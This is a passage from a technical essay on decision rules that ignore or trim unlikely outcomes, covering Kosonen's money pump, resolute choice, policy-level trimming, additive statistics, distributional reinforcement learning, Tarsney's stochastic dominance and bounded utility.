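The tie-breaker in tail discounting has its own drawback, because Kosonen proves that a rule that ignores unlikely outcomes must violate either dominance or Continuity. Suppose two options tie after trimming and the planner prefers the one with the slightly larger jackpot. Mixing that option with even a minute chance of nothing can lower its trimmed score, and the planner then prefers the other option. The table shows which properties each rule satisfies when options have finitely many outcomes.

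| Rule | Continuity | Independence | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | yes | yes | yes |
| Naive discounting | no | no | no |
| Quantiles | no | no | can tie |
| Winsorized expected utility | no | no | can tie |
| Tail discounting, no tie-breaker | yes | no | can tie |
| Tail discounting, with tie-breaker | no | no | yes |
| Catoni balance point | yes | no | yes |

"Can tie" means that the rule never prefers a dominated option but may be indifferent.

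### Kosonen's example

How much a violation of Independence matters depends on the choices it leads to. Kosonen's example for tail discounting treats dollars as units of utility and uses three options: nothing for certain, a sure $1, and a gamble with a 50% chance of $1 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000,000. The planner removes 1% of the probability from each end of an option's outcome distribution.

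Between nothing and the gamble, the planner sensibly chooses nothing. The gamble scores about −500,000.

We now mix each of these with a 98% chance of $1. The safe mixture has a 98% chance of $1 and a 2% chance of nothing. The risky mixture has a 99% chance of $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000.

Trimming the safe mixture removes half the chance of nothing and one percentage point of the chance of $1. That leaves a 97% chance of $1 and a 1% chance of nothing, so the score is 97/98, or about 0.99. Trimming the risky mixture removes the entire chance of the loss and leaves only the $1 outcome, so the score is 1. The planner therefore prefers the risky mixture, although its expected value is about −$10,000.

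Winsorizing 1% at each end gives the same reversal. The loss has a probability of exactly 1%, so winsorizing replaces it with a gain of $1, and the risky mixture scores 1. The 2% chance of nothing exceeds the 1% cutoff and is left unchanged, so the safe mixture scores 0.98.

The size of the loss is irrelevant under both rules, even if the loss is the destruction of everything the planner values. The gamble's odds can also be far worse than a coin toss. If the sure $1 comes up 98.99% of the time instead of 98%, the gamble can lose 99% of the time and the loss still has a probability just under 1% in the mixture. A tail discounter would again prefer the risky mixture, by a very small margin.

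The balance points do somewhat better. With a scale of 1, Huber's function also scores the risky mixture higher, at 0.99 against 0.98 for the safe one, but with a scale of 10 it scores the safe one higher. Catoni's function with a scale of 1 scores the risky mixture at about 0.7, below the safe one. Because Catoni's function is unbounded, a larger loss always lowers the score.

### The money pump, step by step

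Gustafsson counts an agent as money-pumped if it pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew all the choices in advance. Kosonen applies such a pump to the example. The planner starts with the risky mixture, and a trader makes it two offers.

1. The trader offers to replace the risky mixture with a copy that pays half a cent less in every case. If the planner accepts, there are no more offers.
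2. If the planner refuses, chance decides what it gets. With probability 98% it receives $1, and that is the end.
3. With probability 2% it receives the gamble instead. Before the gamble plays out, the trader offers to take it back and give the planner nothing in return.

A planner with foresight reasons backward from the last choice. It would rather have nothing than the gamble, so it knows that it would accept the trader's second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore give it the safe mixture, which scores 0.99. Accepting the first offer would give it the risky mixture minus half a cent, which scores 0.995, so it accepts and pays the half cent.

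But the planner could have refused both offers and kept the risky mixture without paying. Instead, it paid half a cent just to remove a later chance to swap the gamble for nothing, so it ends up half a cent poorer in every state of the world than if it had refused both offers.

The sum is small only because the prize is $1. Tail discounting scales with the stakes, so with a $1 million prize and a correspondingly larger loss, the trader could charge up to about $10,000.

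One might object that the planner could never really have refused both offers, since it would have accepted the second. Kosonen answers that the argument is against the planner's preferences. They prevent it from keeping the mixture for free, which an agent with different preferences could have done.

Gustafsson's version of the argument explicitly assumes that the agent uses foresight and that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. It also assumes that preferences that force an agent into an irrational loss in some possible situation are irrational in every other situation. A designer who expects the planner never to meet such a trader might reject this last assumption, but the planner would still prefer the risky mixture.

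Gustafsson also argues for Continuity, but concedes that the argument isn't quite a money pump. An agent that violates Continuity pays a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in the odds. Kosonen finds this less worrying than a money pump because the agent at least gets something in return.

Maximizing expected utility doesn't rule out every money pump either. Kosonen notes that an agent with unbounded utility violates versions of Independence that cover infinitely many outcomes, and that other money pumps exploit these violations.

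### Less foresight, or more caution

A planner could escape this particular trader by choosing myopically, which means taking whatever looks best at each step and ignoring what it will do later. It refuses the first offer because the risky mixture is better than the same mixture minus a fee. If it then receives the gamble, it swaps it at no charge. It ends up with the safe mixture without paying anything.

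Kosonen reverses the pump so that it exploits the myopic planner. The planner now starts with the safe mixture and pays the trader a small fee to swap it for the risky one. If the 2% event happens, the trader offers to take the gamble back and give nothing in return, and the planner accepts. In every case the planner ends up with what the safe mixture would have given it, minus the fee. Foresight would have prevented this loss, so the planner can lose money with or without foresight, depending on which trader it meets.

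The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a policy called self-regulation for agents with circular preferences. Under this policy, an agent avoids any step that may lead to a result it would have rejected at the start. Kosonen adapts the policy to plans. At the start, the planner would choose the risky mixture over both the safe mixture and the risky mixture minus a fee. But accepting the first offer leads to the risky mixture minus a fee, and refusing it leads to the safe mixture. The planner would have rejected either plan, so the policy rules out both options and can't guide the choice.

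A narrower policy forbids only dominated plans. This rules out paying the half cent, so the planner ends up with the safe mixture, which is what most people would want. Kosonen objects that the policy is hard to justify, because the planner itself ranks the safe mixture below the plan that the policy rules out. The trader can also get around the policy by changing the odds very slightly, so that the offer is no longer exactly dominated and the planner pays.

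### Resolute choice

Under Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990), an agent should choose the best plan at the start and carry it out, even if it would otherwise prefer to change course. A resolute agent would plan to refuse both offers, and the trader would earn nothing.

If the 2% event happens, the planner holds a 50% chance of losing a million dollars and a 50% chance of winning one dollar. The trader offers to take this gamble away for free, and the planner has to refuse. Kosonen thinks no reasonable theory could recommend refusing, even to someone who takes plans seriously.

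Resolute choice looks better when the plans are less extreme. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. This pattern, the Allais paradox, violates Independence. Sticking to a plan might require such a person to take a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million over a sure $1 million. A sensible person could make that choice, so resoluteness is a much smaller sacrifice for the Allais chooser than for the tail discounter.

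Gustafsson rejects resolute choice in general by considering a resolute agent that reaches a point where it would rather deviate from its plan. If the agent follows the plan while still preferring to deviate, it acts against its own preferences, which are supposed to include everything it cares about. If it has changed its preferences to fit the plan, it has avoided the money pump by giving up the preferences that resolute choice was meant to defend.

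The agent might instead care about keeping to its plans for their own sake. Gustafsson replies that the reasons for the plan may no longer apply when the agent has to carry it out, and that a past decision doesn't by itself provide a new reason. An agent that refuses the trader's second offer merely because it could have done better earlier is worrying about a sunk cost. A weaker form of resoluteness, in which the agent keeps to a plan unless it prefers to deviate, doesn't help here because the planner prefers getting nothing to the gamble.

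These objections are strong if preferences at a given moment should depend only on what can still happen, but defenders of resolute choice reject that assumption.

### The case for dropping Independence

*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post, compares Independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians dropped to obtain other consistent geometries. It starts from the economist Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must satisfy Independence if it always carries out its plans and its choices depend only on what is still possible. The post calls the second condition consequentialism and proposes giving it up. An agent that always carries out its plans can't be led into paying to reverse them.

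The post offers two models of such an agent. One comes from ergodicity economics, Ole Peters's program for evaluating gambles by how fast wealth grows over time. The other is an updateless agent, which chooses a complete policy and still cares about possibilities that its observations have ruled out. The post quotes the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who thinks utility theory went wrong by assuming that agents stop caring about such possibilities.

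In the comments, the philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that foresight alone doesn't protect an agent that violates Independence, and the author accepted the correction. Thornley also raised Gustafsson's dilemma. The author replied that an agent valuing whole trajectories neither acts against its preferences nor changes them, because it never had separate preferences about the later step.

That is a consistent answer, and a tail discounter could give it too. It could say that it always preferred the risky mixture as a whole, and never preferred getting nothing to taking the gamble once the gamble was part of that mixture. But it would still choose to keep a 50% chance of losing a million dollars for the sake of a 98% chance of $1 that has already failed to come up. The post shows that an agent can drop Independence without becoming exploitable, but not that every way of dropping it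 leads to good choices.

Other commenters doubted the examples. One argued that the growth maximizer doesn't violate Independence, because an expected-utility maximizer with logarithmic utility would make the same choices. The author disagreed, because ergodicity economics recommends risk neutrality when gains add up instead of multiplying. Another commenter pointed out that ignoring what is still possible means passing up a better option that is currently available, and that people object to money pumps for much the same reason.

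Independence also matters in reinforcement learning. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) describes it as the axiom behind the reward structure of Markov decision processes, and notes that the entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping choices random, violates independence.

### Agents that can bind themselves

One of Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice is that an agent that has made a plan can normally still abandon it. But a designer might build an AI agent that can fix its later choices in advance by deleting the alternatives, and the objection is probably weaker against such an agent.

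Another objection, which also applies to programs, is that the ability to bind oneself is an extra option, so an agent that has it faces a different problem from the one in the money pump. The agent may also have to give something up to bind itself. If it would have to give up too much, it won't use the option and is back in the original problem.

In Kosonen's example, the planner scores the risky mixture at 1 and the safe one at 0.99, so it would pay up to about a cent to bind itself to the risky mixture. The trader first offers to do this for half a cent. An AI that can bind itself for free saves that half cent.

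The gamble has a 1% chance of losing a million dollars. Kosonen considers a planner that can lock in its later choice before it learns whether the 2% event has happened. A tail discounter would lock in the gamble rather than decline it, and would turn down free information that could have changed its mind. Locking in the choice protects the planner from the trader, but also removes the later decision at which it would have given up the gamble.

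## Repeated gambles and plans with many steps

A planner that ignores small risks one at a time can face a large total risk. Suppose it operates for 10,000 days, and each morning it can give up 1 unit of value for a precaution that removes a 10⁻⁵ chance of losing 10⁹ units that day. If it trims 0.1% of the probability from each end of the day's outcomes, it never takes the precaution, because it trims the loss every time. Yet the chance of at least one such loss over the 10,000 days is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^10,000, or about 9.5%.

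Gains add up in the same way. Suppose the planner gets a million independent offers of action B (10⁹ with probability 10⁻⁶, otherwise 0), each as an alternative to a sure 1. If it trims each offer separately, it takes the sure 1 every time and finishes with a million. Accepting B every time would give it a 63% chance of at least one 10⁹ payoff and an expected total of a billion.

### Scoring whole policies

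Pruss thinks the biggest objection to discounting small probabilities comes from repeated gambles. An agent has some chance of living forever, and an immortal agent who keeps turning down the same small chance of a gigantic benefit almost surely misses out on infinite value. Pruss replies that the agent can trim whole policies instead of single decisions. If the offers come often enough, some of the gigantic benefits remain after trimming.

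This works in the example with a million offers. The number of jackpots approximately follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, and trimming 0.1% from each end barely changes the average. Accepting every offer scores about 996 million, compared with one million for refusing them all.

In the daily precaution example, the planner now takes the precaution on 9,900 of the 10,000 days. It skips the precaution on the other 100 because the chance of disaster over those days is just under 0.1%, which is still small enough for it to ignore. When the planner scores whole policies, the threshold limits its total risk over all 10,000 days, and it takes as much risk as that limit allows.

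In *Median utility rather than mean?*, Armstrong had earlier made a similar proposal for the median. The agent makes a single "ultra-choice" by listing every policy it could follow and picking the one with the highest median utility. Armstrong argues that Independence doesn't apply to an agent that chooses only once. A commenter objected that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms were already about single choices, but agreed that violating Independence does no real harm to such an agent.

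Armstrong's main example is a seat belt. Each car ride carries a 1/Ω chance of a death that a seat belt would prevent, for some large number Ω, and buckling up is a trivial inconvenience. If a person takes fewer than Ω/2 rides in a lifetime, the chance of dying this way is below 50%, so the policy with the best median is never to buckle up. Armstrong calls this ridiculous but blames it on looking at seat belts in isolation. People also choose whether to smoke, look before crossing the street or stay away from the edges of tall buildings. If the combined chance of death from all these risks exceeds 50%, a median maximizer takes enough precautions to bring it just below 50%.

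That still leaves a 49.99999% chance of death. Armstrong addresses this by adding injuries to the list of outcomes. Light injuries are much more common than deaths, so an agent that keeps its chance of any harm below 50% has a much lower chance of dying.

One critic in the comments pointed out that a median maximizer has no reason to limit the damage once an outcome is in the worse half. It is indifferent between a 49% chance of death and a 49% chance of a light injury if the other 51% is the same. House insurance is worth nothing to it, because losing the house is a bad outcome even with the insurance money. Armstrong replied that outcomes away from the median in a simple problem are more likely to affect the median in a complicated one. The critic thought this relied on utility being a sum of separate effects, which Armstrong denied.

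The critic also asked why anyone should use the median if its main defense is that it approximates the mean. The median does approximate the mean over many ordinary bets. A planner that uses the median refuses a single bet that costs 0.05 and has a 10% chance of returning 1, because the median result is −0.05. But 100 such bets have a median profit of 5, equal to the mean. Armstrong wants the two rules to agree on such bets and to differ on bets with rare, extreme outcomes.

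But the agreement is much weaker when the value comes from unlikely, large payoffs. A median planner with a million offers of B accepts 693,147 of them, just enough for an even chance of at least one jackpot, and takes the sure 1 for the rest. Accepting each further offer of B would add 1,000 to the expected total but nothing to the median.

### The horizon and the grouping

A planner that scores whole policies has to know how many offers are coming. Suppose it trims 0.1% from each end. If it expects 1,001 offers of B, accepting them all scores about 501, so it refuses them for a sure 1,001. If it expects 1,002 offers, accepting them all scores about 1,502, so it accepts and has a 99.9% chance of getting nothing, when refusing would have guaranteed 1,002.

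The planner may also abandon its plan partway. If the first of the 1,002 offers fails, a planner that evaluates only the remaining 1,001 will refuse them. To finish the plan, it must either use resolute choice, which has the difficulties already discussed, or bind itself to the plan at the start.

The grouping of decisions matters as much as the horizon. Suppose two copies of an AI each expect 600 offers. They refuse every offer if each copy scores its own policy, but accept if they score a joint policy for all 1,200. The offers themselves don't determine which grouping is right. The planner could always group together every decision by every copy, but it would then have to predict all of those decisions before it could evaluate the first one.

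### Two gambles together

The grouping wouldn't matter if the score of two independent gambles together always equaled the sum of their separate scores. The mean has this property, called additivity, but the trimmed mean doesn't. Suppose a ticket pays a million with probability 0.1%, and a planner trims 0.1% of the probability from each end of the distribution. One ticket scores 0, because trimming removes its entire chance of a prize. Two independent tickets have a 0.1999% chance of at least one prize. Trimming removes only slightly more than half of that chance, so the pair scores about 1,001.

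This can cost an organization money even if every part of it follows the same rule. Suppose one department of a firm chooses a pair of tickets over a sure 900, and two other departments each choose a sure 100 over one ticket. The firm now has 200 and two tickets. If every department had chosen the other way, it would have had 900 and two tickets with the same odds.

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, determine which functionals avoid this problem. They consider rules that assign a number to every bounded gamble, depend only on its probability distribution, and assign c to a sure payoff of c. A rule is monotone if it respects stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every payoff level, it has at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance. One building block for monotone additive rules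 is

K_a(X) = (1/a) log E[e^(aX)]

where E stands for the mean and a is any number except 0. This is additive because, for independent gambles X and Y, the mean of e^(a(X+Y)) is the product of the means of e^(aX) and e^(aY), and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. As a approaches 0, K_a approaches the ordinary mean. As a goes to plus or minus infinity, it approaches the highest or lowest possible payoff. Mu and colleagues prove that every monotone additive rule is a weighted average of these functionals. They also show that departments choosing independently are safe from dominated combinations only if they all use the same such rule.

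The table applies K_a to action B and to action C, which loses 10⁹ with probability 10⁻⁶.

| a | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.000001 | −999,999,986 |
| −10⁻⁹ | 632 | −1,718 |
| 0 (the mean) | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1,718 | −632 |
| 1 | 999,999,986 | −0.000001 |

A negative a reduces the influence of rare jackpots but increases that of rare disasters, and a positive a does the opposite. By the formula, B scores at least 2,000 more than C for every a, and therefore for every weighted average. Trimming gives both B and C a score of 0, so it can't be one of these averages. A planner that ignores rare outcomes at both ends therefore can't use an additive statistic.

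Even fewer rules are possible if they must score heavy-tailed distributions. Fritz, Mu and Tamuz (2019), in *Monotone additive statistics on heavy-tailed convolution semigroups*, consider rules that score every distribution with a finite pth moment. For p of at least 1, the only monotone additive rules are nonnegative multiples of the mean, including the trivial rule that scores everything 0. For p below 1, only the trivial rule remains.

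Their proof adds independent random noise to two gambles, X and Y. If X has a higher mean than Y and neither has tails heavier than exponential, wide enough noise makes X plus noise stochastically dominate Y plus noise. A monotone rule then can't rank X plus noise below Y plus noise. If the rule is also additive, the noise adds the same amount to both scores, so the rule can't rank X below Y either.

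### Planning one step at a time

Scoring whole policies also creates a computational problem. Even a planner that only decides in advance on which of 10,000 days to take a precaution has 2^10,000 schedules to compare. Planning algorithms avoid such comparisons with the Bellman recursion, which starts at the last step and works backward. For each action available in a state, it adds the expected immediate reward to the probability-weighted average of the next states' values. The highest of these totals is the state's value. The recursion is exact for the mean because the mean total payoff depends only on the means of its parts.

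Suppose a planner replaces the average in this recursion with a trimmed mean. It takes no precautions, so each day it runs a 10⁻⁵ risk of a disaster that loses 10⁹ and ends its operation. On the last day, the trimmed mean discards the disaster and gives a value of 0. On the day before, there is a 10⁻⁵ chance of disaster and otherwise the planner reaches a state worth 0, so the value is again 0, and so on back to the first day. But the same trimmed mean of the total payoff over all 10,000 days is about −94 million.

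A planner might be able to repair the recursion by passing back more information. In *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) call a set of statistics Bellman closed if a planner can calculate their values in any state from the rewards and the same statistics in the next states. The formula has to be the same for every Markov decision process. The mean alone is Bellman closed, and so are the mean and variance together. They prove that, among finite sets of statistics that are averages of some function of the total discounted reward X, essentially only sets of moments qualify, such as the averages of X, X² and X³.

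Quantiles are not Bellman closed, because finding the median of a mixture of two distributions requires knowing more about each than its median. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) proves that no additional statistics can make quantiles Bellman closed.

Many learning agents store quantiles of the total reward and treat them as equally likely outcomes. Rowland and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of quantiles stored. But with rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, their bound guarantees an average error of at most 1 only with about 60,000 quantiles. In one of their examples, a quantile-based agent chose the action with the lower mean because its quantiles missed part of the tail.

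The same thing would happen with action B. If an agent stores 200 evenly spaced quantiles, all of them are 0, so it values B at 0 even though nobody chose a threshold. With 500,001 quantiles, the highest one equals the jackpot, and the agent values B at about 2,000, twice the true mean.

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) separates evaluating a given policy from finding the best one. For a fixed policy, an agent can approximate a trimmed mean from stored quantiles. The error is at most roughly H²R/(2N), where H is the number of steps, R the range of the rewards and N the number of quantiles. With 100 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and 10,000 quantiles, the estimate is within about 0.5 of the true value. But for a single step with B's payoffs, an agent would need about a million quantiles to guarantee an error of at most 500 under this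 bound.

Finding the best policy is harder. Marthe and colleagues prove that the recursion finds the best policy in every problem only if the functional has two properties. First, it must satisfy a version of Independence, because the recursion selects an action in each state without using what would have happened in other states. Second, adding the same amount to two options must not reverse their order, because the recursion leaves out rewards the agent has already collected.

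Continuous functionals with the first property rank options by expected utility. Adding the second property leaves only the mean, the exponential functionals K_a, and rules that rank options the same way as one of these. The result applies to problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. It holds even if the agent passes the entire distribution of future rewards back from state to state, so a lack of information doesn't cause this restriction.

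The trimmed mean has the second property but not the first. In Kosonen's money pump, the best plan at the start is to take the terrible gamble if the 2% event happens, but the best choice after that event is to decline it. Backward recursion always finds the plan that declines the gamble.

### Keeping track of the past

Adding information about the past to the agent's current state lets the recursion optimize some objectives it otherwise couldn't. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) add the reward collected so far. With a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the recursion can then optimize the expectation of any utility function of the total reward.

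It can also handle conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst x% of outcomes. This measure violates Independence, but the agent can calculate it by choosing a cutoff and averaging the shortfalls below that cutoff. For any fixed cutoff, this is an expected utility problem, so the agent solves it for many cutoffs and keeps the best result.

This method works for a planner that trims only the top 0.1%, since its score is the average over the worst 99.9% of outcomes. Trimming the bottom as well is harder, because the score is then a difference between two such averages, and the planner has to maximize over one cutoff and minimize over the other. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that their recursion works only for a functional that is "indifferent to mixtures", meaning that if one set of gambles is at least as good as another from every starting state, it remains so when the starting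 state is random. The trimmed mean fails this condition for the same reason that it is vulnerable to Kosonen's pump.

The reward collected so far can take a continuous range of values, so the calculation takes a lot of computing time. For several years researchers used a method that seemed to calculate conditional value-at-risk in less time. After every step, it updates a risk level between 0 and 1, which is the share of the remaining outcomes to count as the worst. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an example in which this method picks actions whose conditional value-at-risk it calculates as 100 when the true value is 0.

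Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the error to choosing, at each step, which outcomes count as the worst. These choices may not fit together into one consistent set of worst outcomes for the whole plan. Godbout and Durand prove that the method can score a policy too high but never too low, and scoring too high is the more dangerous error for a cautious planner. They also construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting risk level, and they advise training a separate policy for each level of caution.

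Another approach uses the exponential functionals as stand-ins for a quantile or conditional value-at-risk. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, compute the best policy for every value of a from 0 downward. This produces only finitely many policies, since small changes in a usually don't change which policy is best, and the planner picks the one that does best on the chosen measure. They consider this better than applying a risk measure separately at every step, which usually approximates the intended goal poorly. But the bounds that justify the method are most accurate for light tails, so it is less reliable for heavy tails, where a planner would most want a robust rule.

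### Background uncertainty

So far the planner has scored only what its own actions bring about. But it may care about the total value in the world, most of which doesn't depend on its choice, and it is probably very unsure how large that total is. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) argues that this uncertainty can justify much of expected-value reasoning without the Independence axiom. Tarsney proposes a theory with a single rule: an option is permissible if and only if no other available option stochastically dominates it.

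Without background uncertainty, this rule is so permissive that it doesn't require someone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving 10. Background uncertainty makes it stricter for the same reason that noise helped in the proof by Fritz and colleagues.

Tarsney's example compares doing nothing with a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death. For any level of total value x, the gamble raises the total to x or higher if it succeeds and the background value was up to two units below x. It drops the total below x if it fails and the background value was less than one unit above x. The first range is twice as wide as the second. So if the probability density of the background value never changes by more than a factor of two within three units, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching every level, and it dominates doing nothing.

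This requires the background to be independent of the planner's choice and its result, and the total to be the sum of the background and that result. The background must also have tails at least as heavy as exponential tails. A normal distribution of any width fails this condition because, far out in its lower tail, the density changes by more than any fixed factor within three units. Tarsney proves that, under these conditions, an option with a higher expected value dominates its rival once the background is wide enough.

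For ordinary choices, the background uncertainty need not be very wide for stochastic dominance to nearly agree with expected value. Tarsney models the background with a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, and puts 95% of the probability within 500 lives of the center. Suppose a gamble causes one death with probability 50% and saves two lives with probability p. Its expected value is positive if p is above 25%, and with this background it stochastically dominates doing nothing if p is above about 25.226%.

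However, Tarsney also proves that for any fixed background there is a probability below which no prize, no matter how large, can make an option dominant unless it was already dominant without the background. With the Laplace background above, a gamble that otherwise pays nothing needs at least about a 0.6% chance of winning to dominate a sure payoff of 1. This limit applies to the combined probability of all the prizes, so splitting one outcome into many makes no difference.

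The limit falls as the background distribution gets wider. For B to dominate a sure 1, the Laplace distribution needs a scale of about a million, which puts 95% of the probability within 3 million of the center. For Bostrom's mugger, whom Pascal gives a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise, the scale has to be about 10¹⁶ happy days. Eight billion people who each live 80 years have about 2 × 10¹⁴ days in total. Pascal can keep his wallet if he is unsure only about the lives of people now on Earth, but perhaps not if he also counts distant generations.

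Tarsney thinks that anyone who cares about total value should have a background much wider than 500 lives. A planner that cares only about one narrow task may have hardly any background, so the theory gives it little guidance. Even with a wide background, the theory permits the planner either to accept or to decline a long shot below the limit, so a designer would need a further rule to choose between them.

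If that further rule is tail discounting, the background matters again. A planner that trims 0.1% from each end scores B at 0 when it considers B alone. If it instead trims the distribution of total value, with a Laplace background, B's jackpot moves a millionth of the probability from the middle of the distribution into the top tail. This raises the trimmed mean by an amount proportional to the background's scale. Once the scale exceeds about 160,000, the increase is larger than 1 and the planner chooses B, even though it ignores the top thousandth of outcomes. B becomes dominant only at a much larger scale.

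## Bounded utility compared with robust rules

A utility function is bounded if every outcome's utility lies between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling. The simplest way to bound a utility function is to clip it. A planner with a ceiling of 10⁵ counts any payoff above 10⁵ as 10⁵ and then takes the expected value. Action B (10⁹ with probability 10⁻⁶, otherwise 0) has an expected value of 10⁻⁶ × 10⁵ = 0.1 after clipping, so the planner chooses action A, which always pays 1.

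Clipping moves extreme payoffs to a cutoff that is the same for every action, so the clipped payoff depends only on the outcome. This makes it a utility function, and a planner that averages it maximizes expected utility. Winsorizing also moves extreme payoffs to a cutoff, but it sets the cutoff separately for each action, for example at the payoff that only the top 0.01% of that action's outcomes exceed. How much a 10⁹ payoff counts then depends on what else the action might yield, so no utility function gives the same rankings.

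The truncated mean, one of Bubeck and colleagues' estimators, falls in between. Like Heavy-Q-Learning, it replaces payoffs beyond a threshold with 0. The threshold doesn't depend on the other payoffs, but it rises with the number of rollouts, so there is no ceiling in the long run.

Clipping makes the planner indifferent between a sure 10⁵ and a sure 10⁹. A smooth function such as 10⁵x/(10⁵ + x) avoids this because it keeps rising without reaching 10⁵. With this function, the planner still values B at about 0.1.

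### Limits on size and limits on probability

The table compares clipping at 10⁵ and −10⁵ with Winsorizing the most extreme 0.01% at each end.

| Gamble (otherwise 0) | Expected value | Clipped | Winsorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ with probability 10⁻⁶ (action B) | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −10⁹ with probability 10⁻⁶ (action C) | −1,000 | −0.1 | 0 |
| −10^100 with probability 10⁻⁶ | −10^94 | −0.1 | 0 |
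| 10⁹ with probability 0.5 | 5 × 10⁸ | 50,000 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 10^100 with probability 10⁻³ | 10^97 | 100 | 10^97 |

Both planners refuse B, but they value the last gamble very differently. The gamble's probability is above the Winsorizing planner's threshold, so that planner counts the prize in full and would give up a sure 10^96 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning it. (Under tail discounting, the gamble is worth about 9 × 10^96.) The clipping planner would also choose the gamble over a sure 1, but not over a sure 101.

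With a utility ceiling of 10⁵, a planner gives up a sure x for a chance p of a huge prize only if p is greater than x/10⁵. That means p must be above 0.001% to give up 1, 1% to give up 1,000, and 50% to give up 50,000. Under a trimming rule, the minimum p is the same whatever the planner gives up, and above that minimum a large enough prize can justify any sacrifice.

The ceiling on utility has to be fairly low to stop a mugger. Pascal gives Bostrom's mugger a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping his word, so he keeps his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, only if his ceiling is below about 10¹⁶ days. A ceiling of 10¹⁵ days would be high enough to count the lives of everyone now on Earth, about 2 × 10¹⁴ days, and would make the mugger's offer worth 0.1 days at most. But with that ceiling, a mugger with a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of keeping his word could still make an offer worth 100,000 days. Kosonen notes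 that a bounded agent would pay any mugger something, and that the limit on its losses may fail if the same mugger keeps coming back.

A ceiling of 10¹⁵ days also gives no value to most of the possible future. The 10⁸⁰ centuries of life that Yudkowsky imagines would count for about four times as much as the lives of everyone now on Earth. Expected utility theory doesn't determine where the ceiling should be, so the ceiling is as arbitrary as the threshold in a trimming rule.

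### The case for a ceiling

A planner with bounded utility satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including Independence and Continuity, so it is safe from the money pump that exploits tail discounters. Its utilities lie between fixed limits, so their average can't diverge. Its expected utility therefore always exists, and De Blanc's theorems don't apply to it.

Continuity requires utility to be bounded if it applies to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Kosonen gives a version of the standard argument. If utility has no upper bound, some St. Petersburg game has infinite expected utility. An expected-utility maximizer prefers this game to a sure 10, and a sure 10 to nothing. By Continuity, some gamble between the game and nothing, with a nonzero chance of the game, must be worse than the sure 10. But any nonzero chance of playing the game, even 10⁻¹⁰⁰, has infinite expected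 utility, so no such gamble exists.

Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility, or even that it has a utility function. Its first result assumes that the agent never prefers a gamble to itself and that improving every part of a mixture improves the mixture.

Suppose there is an endless list of prizes, worth 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and an agent always prefers a coin toss between 0 and the next prize to getting the current prize for certain. Consider a lottery that pays 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, 9 with probability 1/16, and so on. Replace each prize with a coin toss between 0 and the next prize on the list. The agent prefers every replacement, so it should prefer the new lottery. But the new lottery pays 1 with probability 1/4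 (half of 1/2), 3 with probability 1/8 (half of 1/4), and so on for every later prize, which leaves a probability of 1/2 for 0. This is identical to the old lottery, so the agent would have to prefer the lottery to itself.

If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker assumption leads to a contradiction. The assumption is that a mixture of gambles is better than nothing if every gamble in it is better than nothing, and worse than nothing if every gamble in it is worse. For example, a lottery might pay 1 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/4, 9 with probability 1/8, −27 with probability 1/16, and so on. Pairing the 1 with the −3, the 9 with the −27, and so on splits the lottery into gambles that are all worse than nothing, because the expected loss in each pair exceeds the expected gain. Leaving the 1 alone and pairing the −3 with the 9, the −27 with the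 81, and so on splits it into gambles that are all better than nothing. An agent that accepts the assumption must conclude that the lottery is both better and worse than nothing.

Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utilities, but concedes that someone whose preferences really are unbounded may not be able to. He suggests that such a person give up using probabilities to describe uncertainty instead. He finds ignoring small probabilities much less appealing than bounding utility, because mixing gambles can then reverse a preference. Tail discounting avoids the contradiction only by rejecting the assumption that improving every part of a mixture improves the whole.

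Several commenters objected that the proofs allow every infinite mixture of outcomes. An agent could keep an unbounded utility function if its beliefs made extreme outcomes improbable enough, as under a leverage penalty. Christiano replied that his own expectations for quantities such as the number of happy people already seem to diverge, as in the St. Petersburg game. Another commenter suggested that physical limits on information might leave only finitely many possible outcomes. Utility would then be bounded by the value of the best outcome, but that bound could be far too high to prevent Pascal's mugging.

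### The devil's deals

The strongest objection to a ceiling is that it makes a planner too cautious about large gains. Beckstead and Thomas show that this problem is hard to avoid. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks like a bargain, but after 50,000 trades the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years and the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹.

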